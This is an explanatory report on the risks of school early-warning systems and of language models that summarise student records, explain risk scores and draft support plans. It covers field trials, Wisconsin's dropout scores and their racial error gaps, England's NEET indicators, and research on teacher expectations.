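# Safety risks of language models that interpret student wellbeing and performance data

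## How student records become risk labels, and where language models enter

An early-warning system uses school records to identify students likely to drop out, fail or disengage. Schools in the United States widely adopted these systems after 2007. Early versions used simple rules about absence and failed courses, and later ones used statistical models that give each student a score. Since about 2024, vendors have added language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that write an answer to whatever a user types. A teacher can now read generated text about a student in the student's profile, ask which students need help first, and get a draft support plan. In October, *Can AI Crack the Code on Some of the Biggest Challenges* (Banerji, 2026) reported that principals were using AI to help reduce absenteeism. In August, the Center on Reinventing Public Education (2026)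 named the districts in Washington State that would try out such data tools, in *Seven Washington Districts Chosen to Pilot AI-Enabled Data Solutions*.

These systems may cause three kinds of harm. They may mislabel students by flagging one who is fine, missing one who is not, or describing a child in terms the record does not support. They may be biased, judging two students with the same record differently because of race, sex, disability or first language. They may also extend surveillance, because software that assesses a child's state of mind needs data on what the child feels, says and writes.

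### Three kinds of data

Performance data are the records a school already collects in order to run: grades, test results, attendance figures and behaviour referrals (written reports that send a student to an administrator over conduct). Wellbeing data are survey answers about belonging or confidence, mood check-ins, and counsellors' and teachers' notes. Communications are the emails, documents, searches and chats that students write.

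Early-warning systems began with performance data because school systems seldom measured emotional engagement directly. For that reason, Balfanz, Herzog and Mac Iver (2007), in *Preventing Student Disengagement and Keeping Students on the Graduation Path*, kept to conduct and coursework when they looked for warning signs in Philadelphia. Many school systems now do measure emotional engagement. Panorama Education, a Boston company, sells schools surveys and a platform for student records, and its *Student Check-ins Question Bank* advertises that districts can hold surveys, attendance and assessments in one place. Staff can also log phone calls, observations and meetings in the platform's shared "support notes". The company's *Student Success Product Guide* shows these notes in a single student profile with grades, attendance, behaviour and self-reported skills.

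Students' communications reach staff by two routes. Monitoring software such as Gaggle scans students' accounts and alerts adults. The newer route is the homework assistant, where a student who asks for help with an essay also produces data about themselves. PowerSchool, a large vendor of school record systems, advertises a feature that summarises a student's chats about assignments for staff, including "behavior trends", and another that alerts staff to potentially concerning content.

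Mistakes are easier to catch in some of these kinds of data than in others. Anyone can check an attendance figure against the register, but a note that a child is "withdrawn" is one adult's impression on one day, and the file contains nothing to check it against.

The running example is an invented student record. A 14-year-old attends 88% of school days. The student's grade average has dropped from 3.1 to 2.4 on the American four-point scale, and teachers have written two behaviour referrals. The student scored low on belonging in a school survey, and a staff member has added the note "seems withdrawn since moving house". These facts would fit a long new bus journey, bullying, a bereavement, depression, or a bad term that will pass.

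### From record to flag to intervention

Most American early-warning systems use the "ABC" indicators of attendance, behaviour and coursework. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) traces these indicators to two studies from 2007, one in Chicago and one in Philadelphia. By the 2014–15 school year, 52% of respondents to a federal survey said they had some version of an early-warning system.

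Balfanz and colleagues followed Philadelphia's 1996–97 sixth-graders, mostly aged 11 and 12, for eight years to see which facts in their sixth-grade records were associated with not graduating. To count as a warning sign, a fact had to apply to about 10% or more of all future non-graduates, and about 75% or more of the students it applied to had to have failed to graduate. Low test scores did poorly on these criteria. The final four signs were attendance of 80% or less, a failed mathematics course, a failed English course, and an "unsatisfactory" final mark for behaviour in any subject. Only 71% of students with the behaviour mark failed to graduate, but the researchers kept it because half of all future non-graduates had one.

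Of the 5,772 students with at least one flag, 2,577 (about 45%) were flagged on the behaviour mark alone. That mark is a teacher's rating, the part of the school record most open to a teacher's prejudice.

Chicago used a simpler rule for ninth-graders, who are mostly 14 or 15. The UChicago Consortium, a research group that works with the city's schools, describes students as "on track" if they have enough credits to move up to tenth grade and no more than one failed semester in a core course. Students who finished the year on track were almost four times as likely to graduate as those who did not. From 2007 the district gave teachers this information during the year, while they could still act on it. Their responses varied widely. Attendance Works, which campaigns against school absence, lists calls home after a missed class, algebra tutoring and homework help.

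Student records still become risk labels in the same basic way. A rule or model turns a record into a yes or no, or into a score to which someone applies a threshold. Students past the threshold get a flag, and an adult looks at it and decides what to do. School counsellors in Wisconsin, for instance, use the state's dropout scores to sort new ninth-graders. A flag helps a student only once an adult acts on it. American Institutes for Research's *Insights for Student Success and Engagement* (2026) describes the adult's part as understanding the student's needs, assigning support and then monitoring progress.

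The calculation that turns student records into risk labels has become harder to inspect. Infinite Campus' *Taking the Mystery out of Early Warning* describes a "GRAD score" that started from Balfanz's indicators and then added machine learning, which uses past students' outcomes to determine how much weight each fact should have. The Kentucky Department of Education tells its schools that their machine-learning system detects changes in a student's record that may increase risk, such as a change in household composition. PowerSchool's Risk Analysis product calculates a probability of graduating, sorts students into high, medium and low risk, and lets a district replace the calculated thresholds with its own.

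Whether a student is flagged can depend on where the threshold is set. The Iowa Department of Education gives schools a list of students absent for 10% or more of an enrolment period. The student in the example record, absent for 12%, would be on that list but would not meet Philadelphia's absence threshold of 20%. The record also shows no failed course, and its two referrals are not a final behaviour mark, though they might well lead to one.

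### Counting the errors

The Philadelphia figures are complete enough to illustrate the standard measures of error. Of 12,037 sixth-graders, 6,875 did not graduate from the district on time or within one further year. The four signs flagged 4,110 of those students, but also 1,662 of the 5,162 who did graduate.

| Term | Meaning | In Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A flag on a student who does not have the predicted outcome. The false-alarm rate is the share of students without the outcome who get a flag anyway. | 1,662 / 5,162 = 32% |
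| Missed case | A student who has the outcome and got no flag. | 2,765 students, or 2,765 / 6,875 = 40% of non-graduates |
| Sensitivity | The share of students with the outcome whom the system flags. | 4,110 / 6,875 = 60% |
| Precision | The share of flagged students who do have the outcome. | 4,110 / 5,772 = 71% |
| Base rate | The share of all students who have the outcome, flagged or not. | 6,875 / 12,037 = 57% |
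| Calibration | Of students given a 40% risk, about 40% have the outcome. | 2,224 / 3,498 = 64% of students with exactly one flag did not graduate, so a stated risk of 64% would be calibrated for them |

The rule's precision was 71%, but flagging students at random would have been right 57% of the time, because 57% of the cohort did not graduate. If the same rule were used in a district where only 10% of students fail to graduate, and its sensitivity and false-alarm rate stayed the same, it would correctly flag about 60 of every 1,000 students and wrongly flag about 290. Its precision would fall to 17%. Any vendor's accuracy figure therefore needs to be reported with the base rate.

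The outcome measure is also slightly imprecise. Balfanz and colleagues counted students who left the district as non-graduates, and 21% of the 2,765 missed cases had transferred or moved. Some of them presumably got a diploma elsewhere.

Wellbeing labels are harder to check than graduation predictions, because a school eventually learns who graduated, but no later event settles whether a student was "disengaged" or "struggling" in March. To fill in this table for a wellbeing label, a school first needs an independent way to find out the truth, such as a clinician's interview or the student's own account.

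### Where language models enter

Two products show the range of uses. Panorama Solara, which Panorama Education launched in October 2024, is a chat tool for school staff that is connected to the company's records and surveys. It runs on Anthropic's language model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Panorama unlocks student success with Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, Panorama serves over 25% of American students and its AI platform operates in 11 states, but the companies do not say what share of students have records Claude processes. PowerBuddy is PowerSchool's family of assistants for staff, students and parents. In July 2024, Rama's *PowerSchool Releases AI-Powered Tools for Students, Admins* described one of these assistants, which answers plain-language questions about data such as absence rates. Nearly everything public about how these products handle student records comes from the companies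 that sell them, so the descriptions that follow are theirs and do not establish how well the products work.

The simplest use is to summarise a record. In Panorama Education's training page for school staff, a teacher opens a student's profile, presses a button and gets three "insights" covering challenges, strengths and progress. Choosing three things from a whole file is a judgement, though Panorama writes that the insights "objectively reflect observations from the data". A summary of the example record could open with the two referrals and describe a discipline problem, or open with the house move and the belonging score and describe an unhappy child, and every sentence in either version could be true.

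A language model can also explain a score that another model produced. PowerSchool's Risk Analysis shows which factors raised a student's risk, though the company does not describe PowerBuddy as explaining them. Panorama comes closer, with a feature that links survey answers and attendance to "likely root causes" of absence. A teacher could also upload a risk report to Solara and ask it to explain the score. Unless someone also supplies the calculation, the language model has only the score and the student's facts. It will write a plausible explanation connecting them, so readers can easily miss that it may not reflect how the score was calculated.

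Language models can also be asked to judge risk directly. Panorama's training page instructs teachers to search for students who are behind in English, focus on those in the yellow and red zones of the latest diagnostic test, and export the list "including demographic information". Teachers then upload the file to Solara, ask it to group students with similar needs, and ask which groups should come first. The test zones are an ordinary threshold that helps determine who is on the list, but Panorama gives no rule for ranking the groups, and the model has the demographic columns available when it ranks them. *Secure AI With a Holistic View*, written by DeFlitch for Panorama, reports that staff in Laguna Beach, California, use an AI search tool to list the "top two, three, five, or ten students who need attention". DeFlitch does not explain whether the software turns that request into an ordinary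 rule, such as a filter on attendance, or leaves the model to determine what "need" means.

The last use is drafting plans. Solara's attendance plan for a named student summarises the data, sets goals, lists possible obstacles and suggests ways to involve the family. It draws on survey scores for self-efficacy, the student's belief that they can succeed. Panorama Education's *AI for Lasting Student Impact* also lists behaviour plans, progress reports and letters home. PowerSchool's *PowerBuddy for Special Programs* advertises that PowerBuddy drafts goals for special-education programmes and "504 plans", which set out a disabled student's accommodations. One tool that Panorama Education describes goes further by drafting a functional behaviour assessment, the special-education document that explains why a child behaves as they do. It works from observation notes and interviews, and its output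 includes a "hypothesis statement". Panorama marks the output as a draft and leaves the final version to a licensed professional.

In practice, staff chain these uses. Laguna Beach's staff find their priority students, read the three generated takeaways, copy the profile and takeaways into the chat, and ask for goals. In Panorama's product guide, staff then add the finished plan to the student's record, and the company's search tool covers intervention plans. A mistaken phrase in the first summary can therefore shape the plan, enter the record and appear in a later search as if it were an established fact about the child. Human review at each step could catch the mistake if the reviewer checks the draft against the original record, not just for whether it makes sense.

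### A rule's reason and a generated reason

A threshold rule is convenient because staff can always find out why it flagged a student. *When AI "Analyzes" Your Students*, an essay by the educator Potkalitsky, describes a girl called Maria who is on the at-risk list because she has missed more than 20% of school days. Her counsellor knows that the absences were medical and that Maria is keeping up, and takes her off the list. This works because the stated reason is the actual reason, and Maria would not have been on the list if she had attended more.

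A language model's explanation of its own output is not guaranteed to be true. If a model describes a student as having a "concerning engagement trajectory" and a parent asks what that means, the model generates new text to fit the question. That text may cite the attendance figure when a staff note led to the description, or the reverse. PowerSchool promises on its PowerSchool AI page that its algorithms and output will be "explainable, and interpretable", without saying how a school could tell a true explanation from one that is only plausible.

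Potkalitsky overstates his case when he argues that such a tool only imitates the style of analysis and does not find patterns in a school's data. Given the example record, a model can correctly report the 88% attendance rate and identify the fall in grades, and current systems can use ordinary code for the arithmetic. Potkalitsky also grants that the old rules probably miss students who struggle quietly, which is a real drawback. A rule gives the reason for its flag, but not the reason for the child's trouble. For the example student, "absent for 12% of days" is true but does not explain why the student was absent.

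A counsellor can read the reason for a student's risk label from the rule that produced it. If a language model produced the label, the counsellor has to experiment, for example by deleting a note about moving house and asking the model again several times to see whether the label goes away.

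## Field trials and state records of early-warning systems

Two randomised trials in American high schools have tested whether flagging students helps them. Neither trial involved a language model. Schools instead received ordinary rules for flagging students based on attendance, behaviour and coursework, along with a team of staff who were meant to act on the flags.

### Two randomised trials

*Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) reports the larger trial, which covered 73 high schools in three Midwestern states and 37,671 students in their first or second year of high school. The researchers randomly assigned 37 schools to use the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS) during 2014–15. The other 36 continued their usual support for struggling students.

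EWIMS combines software with a routine for school staff. REL Midwest, the federally funded laboratory that ran the trial, lists seven steps in its summary, *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*. A team of staff agrees on roles, loads the school's data into a tool, reviews the flags, investigates their causes, assigns help, monitors each student's progress and revises the process. After one year, the schools compared as follows.

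| Outcome | EWIMS schools | Comparison schools | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed 10% or more of school time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

Evidence for ESSA's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS)*, a page on a website that rates school programmes, reports an effect size of 0.23 for chronic absence and rates the evidence "strong". In the EWIMS schools, 10% of students were chronically absent, meaning they missed at least a tenth of the year, compared with 14% in the comparison schools. The effect size, which puts results from different studies on one scale, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' odds of chronic absence (14 to 86 and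 10 to 90), divided by 1.65.

It is hard to say how EWIMS had this effect, because only two schools put the full routine into practice at a moderate or high level, and eight gave up during the year. Staff lacked time and struggled to import data into the tool, and teams lost members and had to train new ones. Faria and colleagues also found that EWIMS schools did not review their data more often than the comparison schools or offer more or different interventions. Teachers may have followed up on absences more without anyone recording it as an intervention, but this is a guess.

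The other trial, which paid for more staff time, took place in Alabama high schools with low graduation rates, according to the funder's description of the project, *Getting Students to the Finish Line* (Institute of Education Sciences, 2012). *Overview and Evaluation of an Early Warning Indicator and Intervention System* (Davis and Mac Iver, 2022) presents the results, which their team had published in 2019. The researchers matched 41 schools on graduation rate and ninth-grade enrolment, almost all in pairs, and randomly chose which schools in each match would get a half-time "promotion coach". Twenty schools got a coach and 21 did not. Each coach used the state's data to find ninth-graders with warning signs and ran a team that met to discuss them.

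Among the 7,985 students, the odds of chronic absence were about 19% lower in schools with a coach, an effect size of 0.12, or roughly half the Midwestern effect. The coaches had no significant effect on course passing. The absence result appears only after adjusting for students' backgrounds and earlier attendance. The raw rates of chronic absence were almost identical, at 16.5% in schools with a coach and 16.6% in schools without one. Adjusting is reasonable because, with just 41 schools, chance can easily leave one group with harder cases, but a result that depends on adjustment is less secure than one that is visible in the raw figures.

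Eighteen coaches examined the data weekly, but only nine held team meetings every two weeks and only eight reached the researchers' threshold for talking with parents. Attendance and grades were better where coaches did more. However, coaches were not randomly assigned to do more, and a well-run school probably makes a coach's job easier and keeps its students in class.

One of several reasons Davis and Mac Iver suggest for the small effects is that Alabama gave its early-warning data to every school, including those without a coach. The trial therefore measured what a coach and a team add when flags are already available, and could not measure the effect of the flags themselves.

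Because the researchers assigned schools at random, they can attribute the differences they found to the programmes, at least for absence. Faria's team measured outcomes after a single year, and the Alabama results cover only ninth grade, so neither shows whether the programmes affected graduation. Comparing whole schools also cannot show how a flag affected any particular student, including one flagged by mistake.

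### What Wisconsin's scores predicted

From 2012, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated each middle-grade student's chance of finishing high school on time. Perdomo and colleagues obtained nearly a decade of the system's data and models, which make it possible to examine individual flags more closely.

DEWS used over 40 facts about each student. Some described the student, such as attendance, test scores, suspensions, changes of school, race, sex, disability and whether family income qualified them for free or reduced-price school lunches. Others described the student's cohort, including its size, average test scores and share of non-white students. Each year the state trained new models on the five most recent cohorts whose graduation results were known, so the model that scored eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained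 on students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

The result was a score from 0 to 100 with a margin of error, usually about three points. According to Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a student was high-risk if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, low-risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate-risk otherwise. Schools could set their own threshold. They also saw separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, mobility and test results. The student in the example record, absent for 12% of a 180-day year, would have missed more than 20 days and so been rated "high" for attendance, whatever the overall score.

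Perdomo and colleagues compared the labels of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97% of low-risk students did, as did 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk students. About 11% of students were labeled high-risk each year. About 30% of them did not graduate on time (the label's precision), three times the base rate of roughly 10%.

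Some of the flagged students who graduated may have done so because the flag brought them help from a counsellor. Graduation records alone cannot distinguish these students from those who were never in trouble, so a correct prediction that led to effective help can be counted as a false alarm.

For every 1,000 students, the published shares imply about 33 non-graduates labeled high-risk, 10 labeled moderate-risk and 25 labeled low-risk, so the high-risk label identified around half of the non-graduates. The true fraction may be nearer a third, because the statewide graduation rate of about 90% implies about 100 non-graduates per 1,000 students rather than 68.

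Another measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen student who graduated on time a better score than a randomly chosen student who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. DEWS achieved 0.80, below the 0.86 estimated in earlier work on the system. Its scores also understated students' chances across the whole range, so a parent who read a score of 60 as a 60% chance of graduating would have worried too much. Students with higher scores did graduate more often, however, and the order of the scores matters more than their level when deciding whom to see first.

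### Did the high-risk label help?

Students labeled high-risk were already worse off than other students, so comparing the two groups' graduation rates cannot show the label's effect. Perdomo and colleagues instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just above and just below the threshold for the label. Because the threshold is arbitrary, these students should be alike except for the label.

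Suppose one student's score plus margin comes to 78.4 and another's to 78.6. They are practically the same student, yet Wisconsin marked one high-risk and the other moderate, and advised schools to attend to high-risk students first. The researchers took the 1,888 students who were within one point of the threshold on either side, in districts that looked at the scores at least once a year. Even inside so narrow a band, students with better scores should graduate slightly more often. To allow for that, the researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the two lines where they reach the threshold. In symbols:

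graduated = α + τH + γ(u − t) + βH(u − t)

Here *u* is the score plus its margin on a scale from 0 to 1, *t* is the threshold of 0.785, and *H* is 1 for students below the threshold and 0 for those above it. The terms with γ and β let the two lines have different slopes. The effect of the label is τ, the gap between the lines at the threshold. If schools ignored the labels, or gave help that did not work, τ should be zero. If the label brought useful help, students just below the threshold should graduate more often than students just above it, despite their slightly worse scores.

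The estimated effect of the high-risk label was a 4.8 percentage point increase in the graduation rate (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). For labelling a student moderate rather than low risk, the estimated increase was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). A five-point increase would be large, about the difference in graduation rate between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or a small harmful one.

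The method depends on students just above and below the threshold being comparable, and the checks supported this assumption. Students did not bunch on one side, as they might if someone had been adjusting scores, and the two groups had similar attendance, race and family income. The size of the estimate is less certain. It rises to 5.7 points when the band is half as wide and falls to 2.4 when it is twice as wide. For girls alone it is almost exactly zero, though that is based on only 782 students.

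The researchers also tested whether adding a student's score improves a prediction of graduation that already uses every fact behind the score. It should if the scores changed what happened to students, but it made no difference. This evidence is weaker, because the score is calculated from those same facts, and students with the same facts get different scores only because the model is retrained each year.

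Neither result rules out that DEWS helped. The discontinuity analysis covers only students close to the threshold, so it doesn't apply to a child with a score of 40. It also compares a high-risk label with a moderate one in a state where every district could see the scores, so it cannot show how Wisconsin would have fared without an early-warning system.

How schools used the scores probably explains part of this result. About two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year between 2018 and 2021, and larger and poorer districts were more likely to do so. Someone who logged in could have downloaded the list, but it is unclear from login records whether a counsellor read it or had a tutor to offer.

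### Errors by race

DEWS was less accurate for white students than for others, and its errors could have deprived the others of help. Among students who in fact had an 80% chance of graduating on time, Perdomo and colleagues found that scores were too low for both groups, at around 35 for white students and 60 for non-white students. A school that worked up from the lowest score would have reached white students before non-white students at equal risk. It would also have reached students without disabilities and those from better-off families before equally at-risk students with disabilities or from poorer families.

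The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, reported what looks like the opposite problem. *False Alarm* (Feathers, 2023) described the state's own unpublished analysis, in which false alarms were 42 percentage points more common for Black students than for white students. A follow-up in September 2023, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson), noted that the investigation had also found educators who had not been properly trained in what the labels meant or how to respond, and students who felt stigmatised by them.

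So the predictions overstated white students' risk by more than other students', yet Black students got more of the false alarms. Both can be true, as a simple example shows. Suppose a system's flags mean the same thing in two groups of 1,000 students. In each group, 40% of flagged students and 5% of unflagged students have the outcome. The only difference is that the system flags 200 students in Group A and 600 in Group B.

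| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the outcome | 80 | 240 |
| Flagged, without the outcome | 120 | 360 |
| Not flagged, with the outcome | 40 | 20 |
| Not flagged, without the outcome | 760 | 380 |
| Base rate | 120 / 1,000 = 12% | 260 / 1,000 = 26% |
| Precision | 80 / 200 = 40% | 240 / 600 = 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 120 / 880 = 13.6% | 360 / 740 = 48.6% |
| Missed cases, as a share of students with the outcome | 40 / 120 = 33% | 20 / 260 = 8% |

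The system makes different errors in the two groups, and parents in each have reason to complain. Among children who would have been fine, it flags nearly half in Group B but about one in seven in Group A. It also misses a third of the Group A children who need help, compared with only 8% in Group B. A counsellor who looks only at flagged students will still find the system even-handed, because a flagged student has a 40% risk in either group.

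No fault in the system produces these gaps. They follow from equal calibration and unequal base rates. The students with the outcome whom the system flags make up a share of the group equal to sensitivity times the base rate. Precision fixes how many false alarms come with each of them, in this case 60 for every 40. Dividing the false alarms by all the students without the outcome gives the false-alarm rate:

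false-alarm rate = sensitivity × [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision]

If a system has the same precision in both groups but the base rates differ, its sensitivity and false-alarm rate cannot both be the same across the groups. The exception is a system that never raises a false alarm, which no school has.

A school could still insist on equal false-alarm rates. To lower Group B's rate to 13.6% without better information about its students, the school would have to withdraw flags at random from about 432 of the group's 600 flagged students, around 173 of whom have the outcome. Missed cases in Group B would rise from 8% to 74%, and an unflagged student in Group B would then be at much higher risk than one in Group A. Better information about who needs help would reduce this trade-off but not remove it.

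In 2019–20, about 75% of Black students and over 94% of white students in Wisconsin graduated on time. Because these rates were so unequal, even a perfectly calibrated system would probably have raised more false alarms about Black students. This explains why there was a gap in false alarms, but it does not make a gap of any size acceptable, and Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) was not equally calibrated for the two groups.

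Whether false alarms or missed cases matter more depends on what happens after a student is flagged. If flagged students get a tutor, a false alarm wastes some of the tutor's time, but a missed case leaves a child without help. Perdomo's finding is then the more troubling one for non-white students. If a flag mainly lowers what teachers expect of a student, false alarms do more harm.

The same pattern appears in predictions about college. In *Inside the Black Box* (2024), Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues built models like the ones universities use and tested how well they predicted which students in a national American survey would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of high school. Among students who did earn one, the models wrongly predicted failure for 19% of Black and 21% of Hispanic students, compared with 12% of white and 6% of Asian students. Among those who did not, the models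 wrongly predicted success for 65% of white and 73% of Asian students, compared with 33% of Black and 28% of Hispanic students. Because the study tested the models on past students, it cannot show what a university would have done with the predictions.

### Whether schools need individual scores at all

Perdomo and colleagues argue from Wisconsin's records that the state could have directed help just as well without scoring individual children. This conclusion is more radical than a call to repair the scores.

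The researchers trained two models on about 160,000 students and tested them on another 40,000. One model used all the available data, while the other used only data about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and local incomes. The researchers then took the 11% of students whom each model rated most at risk, the same share that DEWS marked high-risk. Of the students the full model picked, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked using only school and district data.

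Although the full model was better at finding students in trouble, the two lists could be equally useful for raising graduation rates. If an intervention adds five percentage points to the chance of graduating for any student whose chance is not already above 95%, students at 61% and students at 68% would benefit equally. In a state with about 65,000 students per grade, helping 11% of them would then produce roughly 360 extra graduates whichever list the schools used.

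Targeting support by school works in Wisconsin because its districts are so segregated by income and race that students in the same school tend to have similar chances of graduating. Five high schools account for 10% of the state's students who leave without a diploma. Directing money to those schools does not require labeling any child as at risk, and it allows remedies that a list of names does not, such as smaller classes. The researchers warn against assuming the same would hold in a place like New York City.

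The weak point is the assumption that the intervention helps all students equally. A programme of calls home about absence will do more for students who are often absent, which would favour the individual list. Students on that list attended 88% of the time on average, compared with 91% on the school-based list. The researchers suggest that students nearer to graduating may respond better to help, which would favour the school-based list, but they have no data on this. School-level targeting also misses struggling students in successful districts. About 10% of students in the test were not on the school-based list even though the full model put their chance of graduating below 90%.

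A state can use a model that gives every student in a school the same score to decide which schools need another counsellor, but a counsellor cannot use it to decide which student to see. DEWS was used for both purposes, and the argument against individual scores is much stronger for the state's decision than for the counsellor's.

School-level data are also less intrusive. Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told García Mathewson that using aggregate data where it is sufficient helps with privacy, fairness and civil rights. A state spokesman told her that the department had heard concerns about its early-warning systems for some time and was considering changes.

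Within weeks, Wisconsin DPI told school districts in a letter that it was pausing DEWS, and a companion system for college and career readiness, from 12 October 2023. The department said it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs. It did not mention race, false alarms or the evidence on graduation, so it would be wrong to treat the pause as an admission that the critics were right. Districts were to keep using local data to prevent dropouts. The state's dashboard page still has a notice that the scores are unavailable.

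### England's risk-of-NEET indicators

In the third quarter of 2025, 12.7% of 16- to 24-year-olds in the UK, about 946,000 people, were not in education, employment or training (NEET). Councils in England have a legal duty to identify teenagers who may drop out of education or training. Many use a risk-of-NEET indicator (RONI), usually a list of warning signs that someone checks against each pupil's record.

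The government now encourages this nationally. The Department for Education's *Identify and support young people at risk of being NEET* (2025) gave councils ten principles for using the indicators, with advice on choosing risk factors, recording data accurately and sharing it. The department's *Using a risk of NEET indicator (RONI) approach* (2026), a practical guide updated on 2 July, extends the advice to education providers. There is also a national tool for councils. According to the trade paper FE Week, it combines information on attendance, special educational needs, mental health needs and time in care.

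There is little evidence that early-warning systems keep young people in education. Youth Futures Foundation's *Research into the use and effectiveness of Risk of NEET Indicators (RONIs)*, carried out by the research company IFF, began with a search for published evidence but found so little, especially on effectiveness, that it switched to case studies of seven councils. None of the councils had formally evaluated the impact of its indicator. Staff generally believed that the tools captured risk and that support had improved, but they could seldom check because they had trouble following young people past the age of 18.

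The case studies are more useful on how staff use the tools. Some councils combined live data from schools, social care, youth justice and health services, and one used a machine-learning model. Elsewhere, schools decided who was at risk before consulting the indicator. Everyone interviewed agreed that no tool fully captures a young person's circumstances, and even the most advanced systems relied on schools to fill in what the data left out. Some schools lacked both the training and the staff to use the results. Councils also adjusted their lists by judgement, for example by giving less weight to eligibility for free school meals, but without outcomes to compare against, they could not know whether this made the lists more accurate.

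Blackpool, a town in north-west England with a high proportion of young people not in education, employment or training (NEET), shows how much can go wrong with a simple count of warning signs. In *NEET Risk Index*, Addario, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied Blackpool's indicator before building their own for the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen). Blackpool's schools recorded which of 15 warning signs applied to each pupil, including exclusion, attendance below 85%, a child protection plan, and "mental health and/or wellbeing concerns". Seven or more signs meant high risk, and caseworkers then offered support.

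School staff told the researchers that they sometimes filled in the signs from memory. Some schools did not take part, and the council had data for only 70% to 90% of pupils. Every sign counted equally, although NatCen's earlier research suggested that poor physical health, especially a disability, matters about twice as much as being known to the youth offending team. Nobody had been able to link the scores to what pupils did after 16, so Blackpool could not calculate the precision or sensitivity of its high-risk band, and no evidence supported the choice of seven signs.

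Blackpool would have given the student in the example record a score of zero or one, meaning "no risk" or "low risk". The student's 88% attendance is above Blackpool's threshold, so the score would depend on whether the person filling in the form counted the low belonging score and the note about seeming withdrawn as a "wellbeing concern". Wisconsin would have rated the same attendance "high" risk.

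Addario and colleagues built NatCen's own index, published in April 2026, using a government dataset that links people's school records to their later education, employment and benefits, up to the age of 25. This let them weight each warning sign by how strongly it was associated with becoming NEET, and compare the index's predictions with what happened to former pupils. The index needs only data that schools already report, so staff do not have to fill in forms. It also identifies risk earlier than Blackpool's indicator, which did so at about 16, an age frontline staff considered too late. NatCen found signs of later NEET risk in routine records well before the age at which councils usually look.

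The researchers left sex and ethnicity out of the index because they wanted it to describe things a school or council could act on. Adding those characteristics also did not improve its predictions once the other risk factors were included. Wisconsin's system, by contrast, used race as an input. Leaving out ethnicity does not guarantee equal error rates across ethnic groups, because the other risk factors may be more common in some groups than in others.

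Because the index relies on routine data, it has no information about substance abuse or instability at home. Pupils whose parents withdraw them to be educated at home are hard to find in the records, and some of these pupils are at particularly high risk. NatCen also had to omit mental health because the data were not reliable enough, although poor mental health is an increasingly common reason for being NEET. Testing the index requires following pupils for many years, so its weights reflect what absence or exclusion meant for children who were at school well before the pandemic. A person who is 25 now was in the last year of primary school about 14 years ago.

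## What a risk label does to teachers and students

When a student labeled at risk later fails, the label may simply have been accurate. It may also have contributed to the failure by lowering the teacher's expectations, an effect psychologists call a self-fulfilling prophecy. Researchers were studying this effect in classrooms decades before schools had early-warning systems, and much of the evidence on how labels affect children comes from that work.

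### Accurate expectations and self-fulfilling ones

The best-known experiment is Rosenthal and Jacobson's *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). The researchers told teachers at a Californian elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make unusual intellectual progress. In fact, they had picked about a fifth of the pupils at random, so any extra progress had to come from chance or from the teachers. By the end of the school year, the chosen pupils had gained about four IQ points more than their classmates, with most of the difference in the first two grades.

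Critics have argued about the study ever since. *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, a book chapter by the psychologist Lee Jussim, concludes that it is almost impossible to say what the results justify, and that even taken at face value the effects were "weak, fragile, and fleeting". *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) recounts that Rosenthal repeated the experiment at a school in another part of the country and found no effect. Only slightly more than a third of all replications found one.

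*Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (Jussim and Harber, 2005) reviewed the wider research and put the typical self-fulfilling effect at a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. Suppose teachers expect half of a group of similar students to do well and the other half to do badly. With a correlation of 0.1, about 55% of the first half would score above the group's median, compared with 45% of the second. With a correlation of 0.2, the figures would be about 60% and 40%. Other reviews have found averages from 0.11 to 0.70 standard deviations, so the size of the effect is unsettled. Jussim and Harber also argued that teachers' expectations may predict results mostly because teachers know their students. *Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007), a later encyclopedia entry, described self-fulfilling prophecies as typically small but occasionally large.

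Outside an experiment, it is hard to tell whether a teacher's expectations influenced a student's results or accurately predicted them. Researchers can compare students with the same past results and check whether the ones whose teachers expected more did better afterwards. But those teachers may have noticed something true about their students that past results did not show.

Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang (2020), in *Teacher Expectations Matter*, got further by using disagreements between teachers. They used a federal survey that followed American tenth-graders for a decade from 2002. The survey asked two teachers per student whether they expected the student to complete a four-year degree, as two of the researchers explain in Education Next's *The Power of Teacher Expectations*. When the two disagreed, the student's grades and family could not account for the difference, because both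 teachers were describing the same student. The researchers treated each answer as an imperfect measure of the student's real chances, then estimated whether students with over-optimistic teachers were more likely to finish college.

Papageorge and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 0.12, which means that a 10% rise in a teacher's expectation raises a student's chance of completing college by about 1.2%, for example from 50% to 50.6%. The estimate assumes that when two teachers disagree about the same student, the disagreement is due to error. If one teacher had seen a real talent that the other had missed, part of the apparent effect would reflect accurate prediction rather than the influence of the expectation.

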